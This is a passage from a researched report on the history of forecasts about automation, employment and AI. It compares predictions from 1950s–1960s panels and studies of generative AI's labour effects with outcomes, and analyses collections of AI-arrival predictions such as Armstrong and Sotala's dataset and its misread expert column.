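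Jobs can survive automation partly because lower prices increase sales. If a machine halves the labour in a product, sales have to double for the jobs to survive, and sometimes they nearly do. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines helped to cut the number of tellers in an average urban bank branch in the United States from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 per cent. Together, the two changes left 93 per cent of the tellers (13/20 × 1.43). Online banking then gave people less reason to visit a branch, and the number of tellers nationwide fell from more than half a million around 2010 to about 350,000 by 2023.

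Growth elsewhere in the economy matters more than this for most occupations. Hunt and Hunt divided the roughly four million clerical jobs added between 1972 and 1982 by cause. About three million came from overall economic growth, about 600,000 from the faster growth of industries that employ many clerks, and at most 450,000 from firms employing more clerks relative to other staff. In finance, which had bought the most office technology, that last effect was already negative, but the other two were more than six times as large.

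People also moved into work that had not existed before. In 1950 the census counted 868 computer operators in the country, and by 1980 there were over 400,000. David Autor and several colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of workers in 2018 had job titles that had appeared since 1940.

Particular people and towns were still hurt. American factories employed 19.5 million people in 1979 and fewer than 13 million in 2025, though they produced much more by then. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared regions that received more industrial robots with regions that received fewer, and estimated that one extra robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. Wiener predicted a depression through the same mechanism, but there were far too few robots to cause one.

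### Young workers in the first years of generative AI

US unemployment averaged a little over 4 per cent in 2025, the third year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about 163 million Americans had jobs. Any displacement by AI was too small to see in these totals, so researchers looked for it among the workers most likely to be affected first.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found such an effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, after controlling for firm-wide changes. The number of software developers in that age group had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak. Employment of older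 workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were in jobs where people used AI to do the work for them, with little sign of losses where they used it to help with work they still did themselves.

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies stopped hiring after a pandemic boom, which could also explain the pattern. The Stanford researchers still found it when they left out technology firms and computer jobs. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard studied 285,000 firms and found that those adopting generative AI cut junior employment relative to other firms, mainly by hiring fewer junior workers rather than dismissing them. However, firms that already planned to shrink their junior staff may have been quicker to adopt AI.

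Other studies found almost no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They could rule out an average effect on either larger than about 1 per cent. Users of the models reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time. The Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of American occupations changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in the early years of computers and the internet, and that this trend had begun before the release.

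In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, used records of how people used Claude to measure workers' exposure to AI. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but they did find tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in the most exposed jobs. Anthropic sells Claude, but the results are close to what independent researchers had reported.

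These findings conflict less than they appear to. Suppose 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 are employed, a fifth of them in the most exposed occupations. A 13 per cent loss in those occupations would be about 310,000 jobs, or 0.2 per cent of total employment. The Yale comparison could not detect a loss that small, and an average across Danish workers of all ages could easily hide it. A fall in hiring also does not raise unemployment if graduates take other jobs or stay at university.

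The 2025 studies also predate most of the business use they were trying to measure, judging by Anthropic's quarterly revenue, which grew almost fifteenfold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. A small effect in 2025 is equally compatible with a large effect later and with the pattern of the 1990s, when companies bought many computers and total employment still grew.

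### Whether the early forecasters were wrong or only early

The answer differs between the three claims.

| Forecast | Deadline | Tasks | Occupations | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener 1950 | 1960–70 | late | late, for factory work | expired |
| RAND panel 1964 | 1974–79 | not measurable | late, and smaller so far | no forecast |
| Triple Revolution 1964 | "coming years" | late | late | wrong within five years |
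| Simon 1965 | 1985 | expired | right about services | right so far |
| Leontief and Duchin 1984 | 1990 and 2000 | late, for typing | mixed | assumed full employment |
| Rifkin 1995 | "years ahead" | partly, and late | mixed | wrong for the years that followed |
| Levy and Murnane 2004 | none | wrong about driving | mostly right | no forecast |
| Brain 2003 | 2055 | pending | pending | pending |
| Nilsson 1984, Ford 2009 | none | partly | pending | pending |

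Most of the forecasters expected machines to take over tasks sooner than they did. Machines now type, file, calculate, answer telephones and drive taxis, decades after people first said they would. The forecasters were often right about which occupations would lose work but nearly always wrong about how soon, partly because employment in an occupation can rise for twenty years before it falls, as it did for bank tellers.

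Calling the forecasts about total employment "early" is too generous, because the economy has not moved towards them. About 56 per cent of adults had jobs in 1964, 64 per cent in 2000 and 60 per cent in 2025. Women entering paid work raised the figure and hid the decline among men, and an ageing population has since lowered it. Unemployment has shown no trend since 1950 towards the depression Wiener predicted.

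But this record covers machines that could do only some of what people do. Leontief compared workers to horses, which kept their place in the economy during decades of railways and telegraphs but lost it when tractors and lorries could do nearly everything a horse did. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1920 and about three million in 1960. A horse presumably still had a comparative advantage in something, but its work no longer paid for its feed. People, unlike horses, own property, vote and buy what the economy produces, but no difference between people and horses makes seventy years of partial automation a test of complete automation.

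Wiener's premise implied lower wages more than unemployment, since someone who accepts a slave's terms still has work. A forecast of lower pay would have been somewhat more accurate than his forecast of a depression. Workers' share of American business income fell from about 64 per cent in the 1950s and 1960s to about 57 per cent in the early 2020s. Economists disagree about how much of that fall machines caused, and average pay has still risen a great deal since 1950.

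## Forecasts of legislation against the laws that followed

Many of the people who expected machines to take jobs also expected governments to pass laws in response. The automation panel in the 1964 RAND study made the most detailed forecasts of this kind. Its members proposed ten measures against unemployment and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and the probability that it would be carried out.

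### The RAND panel's ten measures

Gordon and Helmer published the average ratings as words. The last column of the table gives the outcome in the United States.

| Measure | Effectiveness | Desirability | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New types of employment | moderate to high | high | moderate to high | happened, mostly without legislation |
| Retraining for people who lose jobs to automation | moderate | moderate to high | high | yes, under a law of 1962 |
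| All-out vocational training | minor to moderate | moderate to high | moderate to high | partly, from 1963 |
| Education for better use of leisure | minor to moderate | moderate to high | moderate to high | no national programme |
| Massive aid to underdeveloped regions | moderate | moderate | moderate | partly, as in Appalachia from 1965 |
| Two compulsory years of education after high school | moderate | moderate | moderate | no |
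| A work week 20% shorter | minor to moderate | neutral to moderate | moderate to high | no |
| Massive public employment, as in the 1930s | minor to moderate | neutral | moderate | partly, in the 1970s |
| A retirement age five years lower | minor to moderate | neutral | moderate | no, Congress raised it |
| Protection of household and service jobs from automation | nil to minor | negative | minor | no general law |

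The ratings don't specify a deadline or a country. Most of the study's participants were American and it covered a period of up to fifty years, so American law up to 2014 is a reasonable test. Later changes in the law would not alter the verdicts.

The panel was right about retraining, but this was an easy forecast because Congress had passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in March 1962, more than two years before RAND published the study. President John F. Kennedy had asked Congress for the programme on 25 May 1961. Conversable Economist (2014) quotes his request, which was to train or retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years because "automation and industrial change" had made their skills obsolete. The programme trained roughly two million people in a decade, though as unemployment fell it increasingly served poor and young people instead of displaced factory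 workers. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of a presidential commission on automation, still described it as "experimental in scale". Later acts replaced it in 1973, 1982, 1998 and 2014, so the country has had a federal training law ever since.

Congress had also passed laws for three other measures before the study appeared: aid to depressed regions (1961), public works to create jobs (1962) and vocational training (1963). All three grew in the following years. The public jobs programme peaked in 1978, when it employed about 750,000 people. The Works Progress Administration, the 1930s agency that the panel had in mind, employed about 3.3 million at its peak, when the labour force was roughly half as large. Congress expanded public employment in the 1970s because of recessions, not automation, and ended the programme in the early 1980s.

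No comparable law preceded the five remaining legislative measures, and Congress enacted none of them. A baseline forecast that Congress would continue what it had already begun would therefore have been right about all nine measures that needed government action. The panel was clearly right about retraining and protecting service jobs, but it gave at least a moderate probability to four measures that were never adopted.

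Its worst miss was the forecast of a shorter work week. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires employers to pay most workers extra after a set number of hours, which has been 40 a week since 1940. A 20 per cent cut would have made it 32. The panel had some reason to expect a change, because the main union federation, the AFL-CIO, was campaigning for 30 hours' work at 40 hours' pay. But The American Interest reports that Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union, was unenthusiastic because he doubted that Americans would use the extra leisure intelligently. President Lyndon Johnson had opposed even a 35-hour week in his January 1964 State of the Union address, arguing that it would raise costs and share out existing jobs without creating new ones. The threshold is still 40 hours in 2026. In 2024 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to lower it to 32, citing automation and AI,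 but Congress did not pass it.

In 1983 Congress passed a law raising the age for a full public pension in stages from 65 to 67, the opposite of what the panel had thought fairly likely. It did so because people were living longer and the pension fund was close to running out of money. Men had been able to take a reduced pension at 62 since 1961, and many did, so by the 1990s the typical American man retired about three years earlier than in the early 1960s. Earlier retirement, which was part of what the panel expected, therefore happened without the law it had rated.

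### France's earlier pensions and shorter week

France passed laws of both kinds. A government order of March 1982 lowered the age for a full state pension from 65 to 60, the five-year reduction the panel had specified. Another order that year cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39, and laws of 1998 and 2000 cut it to 35.

The pension change fulfils the RAND forecast if a change in any country counts. The laws on working hours do not, because 35 hours is only 12.5 per cent less than 40. The French 35-hour figure is also a threshold for overtime pay, much like the American one, and full-time employees in France still usually work about 39 hours.

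The governments that changed the law were responding to unemployment from every cause, and automation was at most a small part of their motive. President François Mitterrand had promised retirement at 60 as a matter of justice for people who had started work young, and his government hoped that the retirements would free jobs for the unemployed. The 35-hour laws were also meant to share out work, at a time when more than one French worker in ten was unemployed. Computers did figure in the wider debate, and in 1978 Simon Nora and Alain Minc had warned the previous president, in *The Computerization of Society*, that computers might eliminate up to 30 per cent of the jobs in banking.

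Crediting the panel for the French pension law seems too generous, because at least one of nearly 200 countries will probably pass almost any law a panel can think of over sixty years. France has also partly reversed the change. Parliament raised the minimum age to 62 in 2010. In 2023 the government pushed through a further rise to 64 without a vote on the bill in the National Assembly, but Parliament suspended that rise in late 2025.

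### Economic minima by international agreement

The panel dated only one of its social policy forecasts, which was that international agreements would guarantee everyone in the world certain economic minimums, paid for by automation's high output. The median date was 2024, and the quartile range was 2018 to 2100.

Respondents first estimated when a *society* would exist that guaranteed these minima, but the later questionnaire covered only agreements. Governments can sign an agreement long before anyone benefits from it, so the new wording made the target easier to meet. Gordon and Helmer still treated the item as a forecast of real change. They listed the removal of "potential pressures toward war" as one possible result, and in their picture of 2100 such agreements have presumably provided everyone with the necessities of life.

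The nearest thing to such an agreement is the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966, about half a century before the forecast date. It recognises rights to social security and to an adequate standard of living, and more than 170 countries have joined it. The United States signed in 1977 but has never ratified it.

The covenant should not count, because it requires governments only to work towards these rights as far as their resources allow, not to guarantee them, and it has no connection with automation. The International Labour Organization estimated that nearly half the world's people had no social protection benefit of any kind in 2023. The median forecast has therefore expired, with a wait ratio of at least 62/60, or just over 1. The miss is very small so far, and the panel members who gave 2100 or later, at least a quarter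 of the total, may still be right. But there is no sign of such a treaty in 2026, and the ratio will keep rising.

### The guaranteed income

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wanted the United States to guarantee incomes immediately and on its own. Its memorandum of March 1964 urged "an unqualified commitment" to provide every individual and family with an adequate income as a right. This income would replace unemployment insurance and welfare. For the transition, the memorandum proposed training 100,000 extra teachers a year, building as many as a million low-cost homes a year, and spending at least $2 billion a year on public works. It estimated that each billion dollars of public works would provide 150,000 to 200,000 jobs, so $2 billion would have employed 300,000 to 400,000 people.

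This was a recommendation, so it did not become a failed forecast when Congress ignored it. A claim that a law ought to pass can be right even if the law never passes. People who collect old predictions often confuse the two, because proposals and forecasts both describe a future with the law in it.

In its covering letter to Johnson, however, the committee did forecast that the changes under way would compel, "in the very near future and whether we like it or not", public measures far more radical than any then proposed. Sixty-two years later, no American law gives every family an adequate income, so the forecast was wrong about the timing. The letter also predicted unprecedented economic and social disorder if the government did not adopt policies like the committee's. The government did not adopt them, and no economic disorder since has been as bad as the depression of the 1930s.

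Two of the signatories, the economist Robert Theobald and the car worker James Boggs, disagreed with the transitional programme. They thought machines would fill any new conventional jobs, so schemes to create such jobs would have little point. The White House replied within weeks, promising to give the analysis thoughtful consideration and mentioning that the president had already asked Congress for a commission on technology.

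### The commission of 1966

Senators had been working on such a commission for some time. A resolution of July 1963, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), listed responses to automation that industry and government must explore, including retraining, help with moving, early retirement and pay during unemployment. Several of these resemble the RAND panel's measures, so the panel may have drawn on ideas already circulating in Washington.

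Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. The New York Review of Books noted that only two of the commission's fourteen members were economists. The others included Reuther, civil rights leader Whitney Young, and IBM head Thomas Watson, who dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because IBM made them.

In its one forecast, the commission saw no evidence that technological change over the next decade would be too fast for growing demand to offset, provided the government managed demand properly. The forecast held up well. Unemployment reached 8.5 per cent in 1975, but that followed an oil shock and a recession, and productivity growth had already slowed.

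Most of the report consists of recommendations, and they went surprisingly far for a body that had just rejected the idea of an automation crisis:

- **Public jobs.** The government would be the "employer of last resort" for people who could not find other work. The job programmes of the 1970s went a short way towards this, but Congress removed the guarantee of a job from the full-employment act it passed in 1978.
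- **A floor under family income.** Allowances would gradually remove the need for means-tested welfare. In 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed $1,600 a year for a family of four with no other income, about $14,000 in 2026 money. The House of Representatives passed the plan in 1970 but the Senate never did. Congress later created narrower programmes, a minimum income for old and disabled people in 1972 and a tax credit for low-paid workers in 1975.
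- **Fourteen years of free public education.** Tennessee made two-year colleges free for most school leavers in 2015 and a number of states have done something similar, but there is no national right.
- **A national computerised system for matching people to jobs.** The government launched a website of this kind in 1995 and closed it in 2007, by which time commercial sites did the same thing.
- **A federal employment service.** The states still run their own employment offices.

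A recommendation is weak evidence of what its authors forecast, and the income floor is a particularly clear example. The Triple Revolution committee wanted guaranteed incomes because it thought jobs were disappearing, while the commission wanted an income floor even though it thought jobs would remain plentiful. The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, pointed out in the introduction that nearly 35 million Americans were poor in 1963, and that about half of them lived in households whose main earner had a full-time job.

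The commission's support was also a poor guide to which proposals would become law. Most of the larger ones failed, though they must have looked fairly likely to succeed when both the head of IBM and the leader of the car workers' union could sign them. Conversable Economist remarks that the report's description of the problem sounds modern, while its policies seem "fairly extreme" by today's standards.

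### Whether the panel was forecasting or hoping

The RAND panel rated desirability and probability separately, but Gordon and Helmer noticed that the ratings were highly correlated. If each step on the verbal scales counts as one point, the correlation across the ten measures is about 0.8. Leaving out the protection of service jobs, which the panel disliked and thought unlikely, lowers it to about 0.6.

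Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would a sensible belief that legislators prefer good policies to bad ones, and the ratings can't be used to tell which it was. The outcomes count somewhat against the second explanation, because education for leisure was among the measures the panel liked best and nothing came of it. People took the idea seriously in those years. According to The American Interest, the sociologist David Riesman proposed a federal Office of Recreation to help Americans cope with their free time.

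The panel's forecast of a shorter work week was wrong, but wishful thinking does not explain the error. The members were lukewarm about shortening the week and still rated it one of the likelier measures, apparently because they believed unions would win it whether or not it was a good idea.

### Legal rights for machines

A few writers before 2010 expected that the law would eventually have to consider whether machines could have rights. In 1964 the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought it entirely possible that robots would one day exist and insist that they were conscious. He gave no date, but Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that by 2029 there would be growing discussion of the legal rights of computers.

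The best-known example is a short 2006 paper, *Utopian Dream or Rise of the Machines?*, one of more than 200 that consultants wrote for the British government's Horizon Scanning Centre. It looked about fifty years ahead and suggested that if people achieved true artificial intelligence, there might be calls to extend human rights to robots. Robots with full rights might vote, pay taxes and perhaps do military service, and states might owe them housing and "robo-healthcare". Newspapers around the world reported this as a prediction. Owen Holland, a British researcher on machine consciousness, called the paper poorly informed.

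The prediction is weak because its condition may never hold, and even if it does, the paper says only that calls *may* follow. Such calls have already come. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, mainly so that the law could make them liable for damage. More than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea, and the Commission never proposed it. Saudi Arabia announced the same year that it had made a talking robot called Sophia a citizen, but this was a publicity event at an investment conference and created no general rule.

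A stronger version of the forecast, that governments will grant machines rights by about 2056, is still pending. Legislation has so far gone the other way, with Idaho barring legal personhood for AI in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Kurzweil's more modest forecast of growing discussion of machine rights came true three years early, although nobody could measure exactly when the discussion began to grow.

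### The AI laws of 2026

Gordon and Helmer reported "almost complete acceptance" among their respondents that regulative legislation would be necessary. An early questionnaire included an item on the date of "anti-automation legislation", but the item did not make the final list. If these phrases meant broad laws on the machines themselves, such laws followed roughly sixty years later.

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is the broadest such law. It bans a few uses, such as software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act treats software that helps to hire, promote or dismiss people as high-risk, but the duties for such software do not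 yet apply in late 2026.

In the United States, states have legislated before the federal government. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and protects employees who raise safety concerns. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

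The new laws deal mainly with machines that might do harm and with the companies that build and use them, whereas the RAND panel, the Triple Revolution committee and the commission of 1966 were mostly concerned with people who lost their jobs to machines that worked properly. The RAND questionnaire had asked about unemployment, so the panel's ten measures were unlikely to include safety tests.

The committee came closest to the idea of controlling the technology. Its programme called for government to use its licensing power "to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation", the committee's word for automation by computer, in order to minimise hardship from lost jobs. Neither the European Act nor the Californian law requires a developer to obtain a licence before training a model. China comes nearer to this, since companies there must register public chatbots and similar services with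 the authorities and submit a security assessment.

The measure the panel considered least likely, protecting service jobs, has also begun to appear in small ways. In 2024 California required that a qualified person teach every community college course, and in 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy without a licensed professional. Legislators defended these rules mainly as protection for students and patients, but the rules also keep some jobs for people.

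California also legislated in 2026 on employers who let AI alone decide whom to fire, after the governor had vetoed a broader bill the year before. A French law of 1978 already prohibited basing any public or private decision that involved judging a person's conduct solely on an automated profile of that person, and European data protection law has contained a similar rule since 1995. The French legislators of 1978 anticipated this part of AI law better than any of the forecasters did. Such rules govern how an employer reaches a decision about a particular worker, so they do not stop a human manager from deciding to replace an entire department with software, which is what worried people in 1964.

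## Statistical studies of collected AI predictions

A few examples of foolish or shrewd predictions about AI can't show which kind is typical. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to settle the question by counting predictions. People still cite the paper for two claims. One is that AI is always about twenty years away. The other, which rests on a spreadsheet mistake, is that experts predict AI's arrival no better than anyone else.

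### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They collected 257 predictions made since 1950, using a broad definition that included arguments that computers cannot think because they have no bodies. Armstrong and Sotala could interpret 95 of these as giving a date for human-level AI.

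Few forecasters had named one plain year, so Armstrong reduced each statement to a single date:

- For a range, he took the midpoint.
- For a year with a 50 per cent chance attached, he took that year.
- For a survey or panel, he took the median expert's date.
- For a machine somewhat below or above human level, he left the date as it was, because the two kinds were about equally common.

A phrase like "within thirty years" was harder to code as a single date. It may mean thirty years from now, or a range that starts today and has its midpoint in 15 years. Armstrong read extracts from the sources and judged each case. If he often chose the midpoint, this rule would itself have produced dates 15 to 25 years ahead, since "within thirty years" becomes 15 and "within fifty years" becomes 25.

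Forecasts that look alike in a list of dates can also refer to different events. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) compares the answers of two researchers whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed. Pei Wang had in mind a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, even if its abilities differed from theirs. Nils Nilsson changed the question to when machines could do about 80 per cent of human jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts' median dates in a later survey differed by more than 69 years between a question about doing most professions as well as a typical person and one about the automation of labour.

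### Wide disagreement and a cluster at twenty years

Armstrong and Sotala expected AI predictions to be poor even before they analyzed them. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when a task comes up repeatedly, breaks down into parts and gives quick feedback. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive does so a few times at most and may not live to learn the result. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", such as making faster chips, from "insight". Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved.

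Armstrong and Sotala found the predicted dates as scattered as they had expected. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so many of them must be wrong by decades whatever happens. Of the 62 predictions the paper classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and the intervals they gave were distributed in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise improved the predictions, and thought recent forecasters might well be making the same errors as those who had failed.

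The popular explanation for the cluster is that a date twenty years away is close enough to seem relevant but far enough off that the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check it. Armstrong and Sotala call their figures weak evidence that forecasters prefer such dates. In their data, 36 per cent of the predictions fell in a ten-year window, compared with the 20 per cent expected if predictions were spread evenly over fifty years. The excess is noticeable, but nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside the window.

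### The misread column

Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Eight of its columns recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, for instance from a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The last of these was marked for 62 predictions and unmarked for 33, which are exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts that Armstrong and Sotala reported. Sotala agreed that someone must have misread the column.

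The "expert" label apparently covered experts who relied on intuition, as well as laymen who relied on experts. AI researchers who gave reasons for a date, such as Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, therefore counted as non-experts. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose quotation Minsky denied, counted as an expert. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and two others appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions and explained only some of them. Grace found about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group.

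The finding that experts and non-experts make the same predictions therefore does not hold. The paper actually compared unexplained expert judgement with everything else, and the similarity suggests that giving reasons made little difference to the predicted date. The finding that forecasters disagree widely still holds because it does not depend on the column. The cluster of predictions also holds, but it cannot be used to compare experts with non-experts.

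Losing this evidence does not show that experts predict better than non-experts. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* directly compared the two groups by putting the same question to specialists in AI and robotics and to non-experts. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) gives the non-experts' median as 2039, much earlier than the specialists'. Nobody can say which group was closer until human-level AI arrives.

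### Four groups of forecasters

AI Impacts had meanwhile reduced the database from 95 entries to 65, as described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed survey results, duplicates, repeat predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that did not concern general AI, and it added some predictions that the original search had missed. It also replaced Armstrong's midpoints with the year by which each forecaster implied that AI was more likely than not to arrive, so "within thirty years" was now counted as thirty years. The median date in the edited data was 2030 under Armstrong's rules and 2037 under the new rule.

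The editors grouped the forecasters by what they worked on. After Grace's discovery, Armstrong replaced the faulty comparison with one between these groups. The table combines his percentages with AI Impacts' median dates.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in over 75 years | Median date, predictions before 2000 | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | none | 2033 |
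| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 1988 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2036 | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2024 | 2042 |

These groups are small. The percentages fit totals of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 54 per cent probably represents seven predictions and the 13 per cent one.

Armstrong still saw a clear preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the "others". But the overall share in that window is 36 per cent, the same as in the original paper, where the window was 10 years wide rather than 15. The predictions are therefore less clustered than before, perhaps because the editors removed duplicates and stopped taking midpoints.

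In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, AGI researchers gave a median date 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by about five years, and the least optimistic by at least sixty. The "others" gave much later dates than the AI researchers, whereas the non-experts in the 2017 survey gave earlier dates than the specialists, so laymen who publish a date for AI are evidently not typical laymen.

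### Old predictions and failed predictions

Predictions from before and after 2000 look similar in the edited data. The share of forecasters who expected AI within any given number of years never differed by more than about 15 percentage points between the two periods, a gap that could easily be due to chance. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the comparison provides little evidence about the long run.

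All six predictions from before 1980 allowed less time than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of this happening by chance is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 per cent. This fits the reputation of the field's founders for optimism, but six published statements are weaker evidence about researchers generally than Michie's poll of 67, which had a median of 40 or 50 years.

People who always expect AI in about thirty years may be ignoring the evidence of the years that have passed, but AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that a reasonable forecaster could also keep giving the same estimate. Someone who gives AI a constant 2.3 per cent chance of arriving each year would forecast a median wait of thirty years in 1990, and the same wait in 2010 if AI had not arrived.

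The same page describes a flaw, unrelated to the spreadsheet, in how Armstrong and Sotala used the failed predictions. Predictions with short horizons fail sooner, so they are overrepresented in any collection of failures. Suppose that every year from 1980 to 2009 one person predicted AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2009, 20 of the ten-year predictions, 10 of the twenty-year ones and none of the thirty-year ones would have failed. The failed predictions would have a much shorter average horizon than the full set, even though people made the same three predictions every year.

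If the failed predictions match the full set, later forecasters must have given a different mix of answers from earlier ones. The resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala saw is therefore no reason to think that recent predictions share the faults of older ones. They may still share them, but more recent predictions have to come due before anyone can tell. The median predicted date in the original database was 2030, so at least half of its predictions are still pending in 2026.

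### Predictions and the forecaster's lifespan

Another old suspicion is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, called this the Maes-Garreau law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Some of Maes's colleagues hoped to copy their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she compared the dates they gave for this with the years they would turn seventy. A colleague recalled that the two matched in every case, but Maes did not keep the data. Kelly collected predictions of the singularity and found that half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100.

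His law states that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Sotala tested this on the AI database, assuming a life expectancy of 80, and found that fewer than half of the predictions did. His calculations, posted in the comments on Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions*, put 31 predictions before the forecaster's expected death and 34 after it. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 fell before and 27 after.

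However, whether the law holds depends on the assumed lifespan. Sotala also listed the gap between predicted date and expected death for 37 predictions, and 18 of the dates fell within the forecaster's expected lifetime. If everyone lives twenty years longer, as Kelly assumed, the number rises to about 27, which is most of them. Few people live to 100, so this assumption supports the law only for forecasters who expected to live unusually long.

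Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger claim that predictions cluster around the forecaster's expected death. Only 6 of the 37 predictions (16 per cent) fell within five years of it, as did 12 of 55 (22 per cent) in the larger sample used for the paper. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between forecasters' ages and the number of years until their predicted dates. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive on their own eightieth birthday, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a 70-year-old a wait of ten, and the correlation would be −1.

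Nine predictions in Sotala's list do place AI in roughly the last ten years of the forecaster's expected life, compared with three in the decade before and five in the decade after. Chance could easily produce this small peak. So could the habit of saying "twenty years", because a 55-year-old who says it is predicting AI at age 75, even without considering their own life expectancy.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law may still hold for predictions of mind copying, which would directly save the forecaster from death. Human-level AI would not offer the same personal benefit. Without Maes's data, nobody can check whether her colleagues were as hopeful as she reported.

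### Which predictions enter the record

All these studies depend on which predictions people published and which ones collectors recorded. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why predictions of early dates are more likely to be included. Writers prefer to say surprising things, and people who expect AI in ten years worry about it more than people who expect it in a hundred. The author of a book about 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it by then, but may not if they expect it in 2080.

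Collectors can also skew the data by what they leave out. Wang and Potter's original database included Kurzweil's side of his bet with Mitch Kapor about the Turing test but not Kapor's. It also contained several predictions of "70 years" from a group whose members had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The database included only those who chose 70 years, so the figure reflected the question more than the group's opinion.

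Surveys are hard to weight against individual predictions. Michie's poll was entered in the database as one prediction, although its 67 answers would have made up about 40 per cent of the database if entered separately. AI Impacts removed surveys altogether, which avoids the weighting problem but leaves mostly predictions from people who volunteered them.

The analysis also left out predictions without dates. Armstrong noticed that people in the early decades were quite willing to call AI impossible, a claim that can't be plotted on a graph of dates. If only 20 of the 162 undated predictions, which were of various kinds, meant "never", including those 20 would move the median from the 48th earliest date to the 58th. Armstrong suspects that sceptics have since switched from "impossible" to "in a century or two", which would make timelines seem to lengthen even if opinion had stayed the same.

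The choice of which predictions to quote can by itself greatly change how soon researchers seem to expect transformative AI. For example, suppose 100 researchers fall into ten groups of ten, and the groups expect to wait 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 100 and 200 years. The boldest tenth are the ten researchers who say 10 years.

| Whom the press quotes | Number quoted | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
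| Everyone | 100 | 45 years |
| The boldest tenth and half of the others | 55 | 40 years |
| The boldest tenth and a fifth of the others | 28 | 25 years |
| Only the boldest tenth | 10 | 10 years |

If AI arrived after 45 years, the researchers' median forecast would have been exactly right. But a historian who had only the boldest tenth of the forecasts would calculate a wait ratio of 4.5 and conclude that the field was far too optimistic.

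The real effect seems to be closer to the second row of the table. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, and the surveys gave median dates from 2 years earlier to 23 years later than the statements did. It puts the typical difference at under a decade, which is far too small to explain why Simon or Minsky missed by so much but could explain part of the difference between famous predictions and polls.

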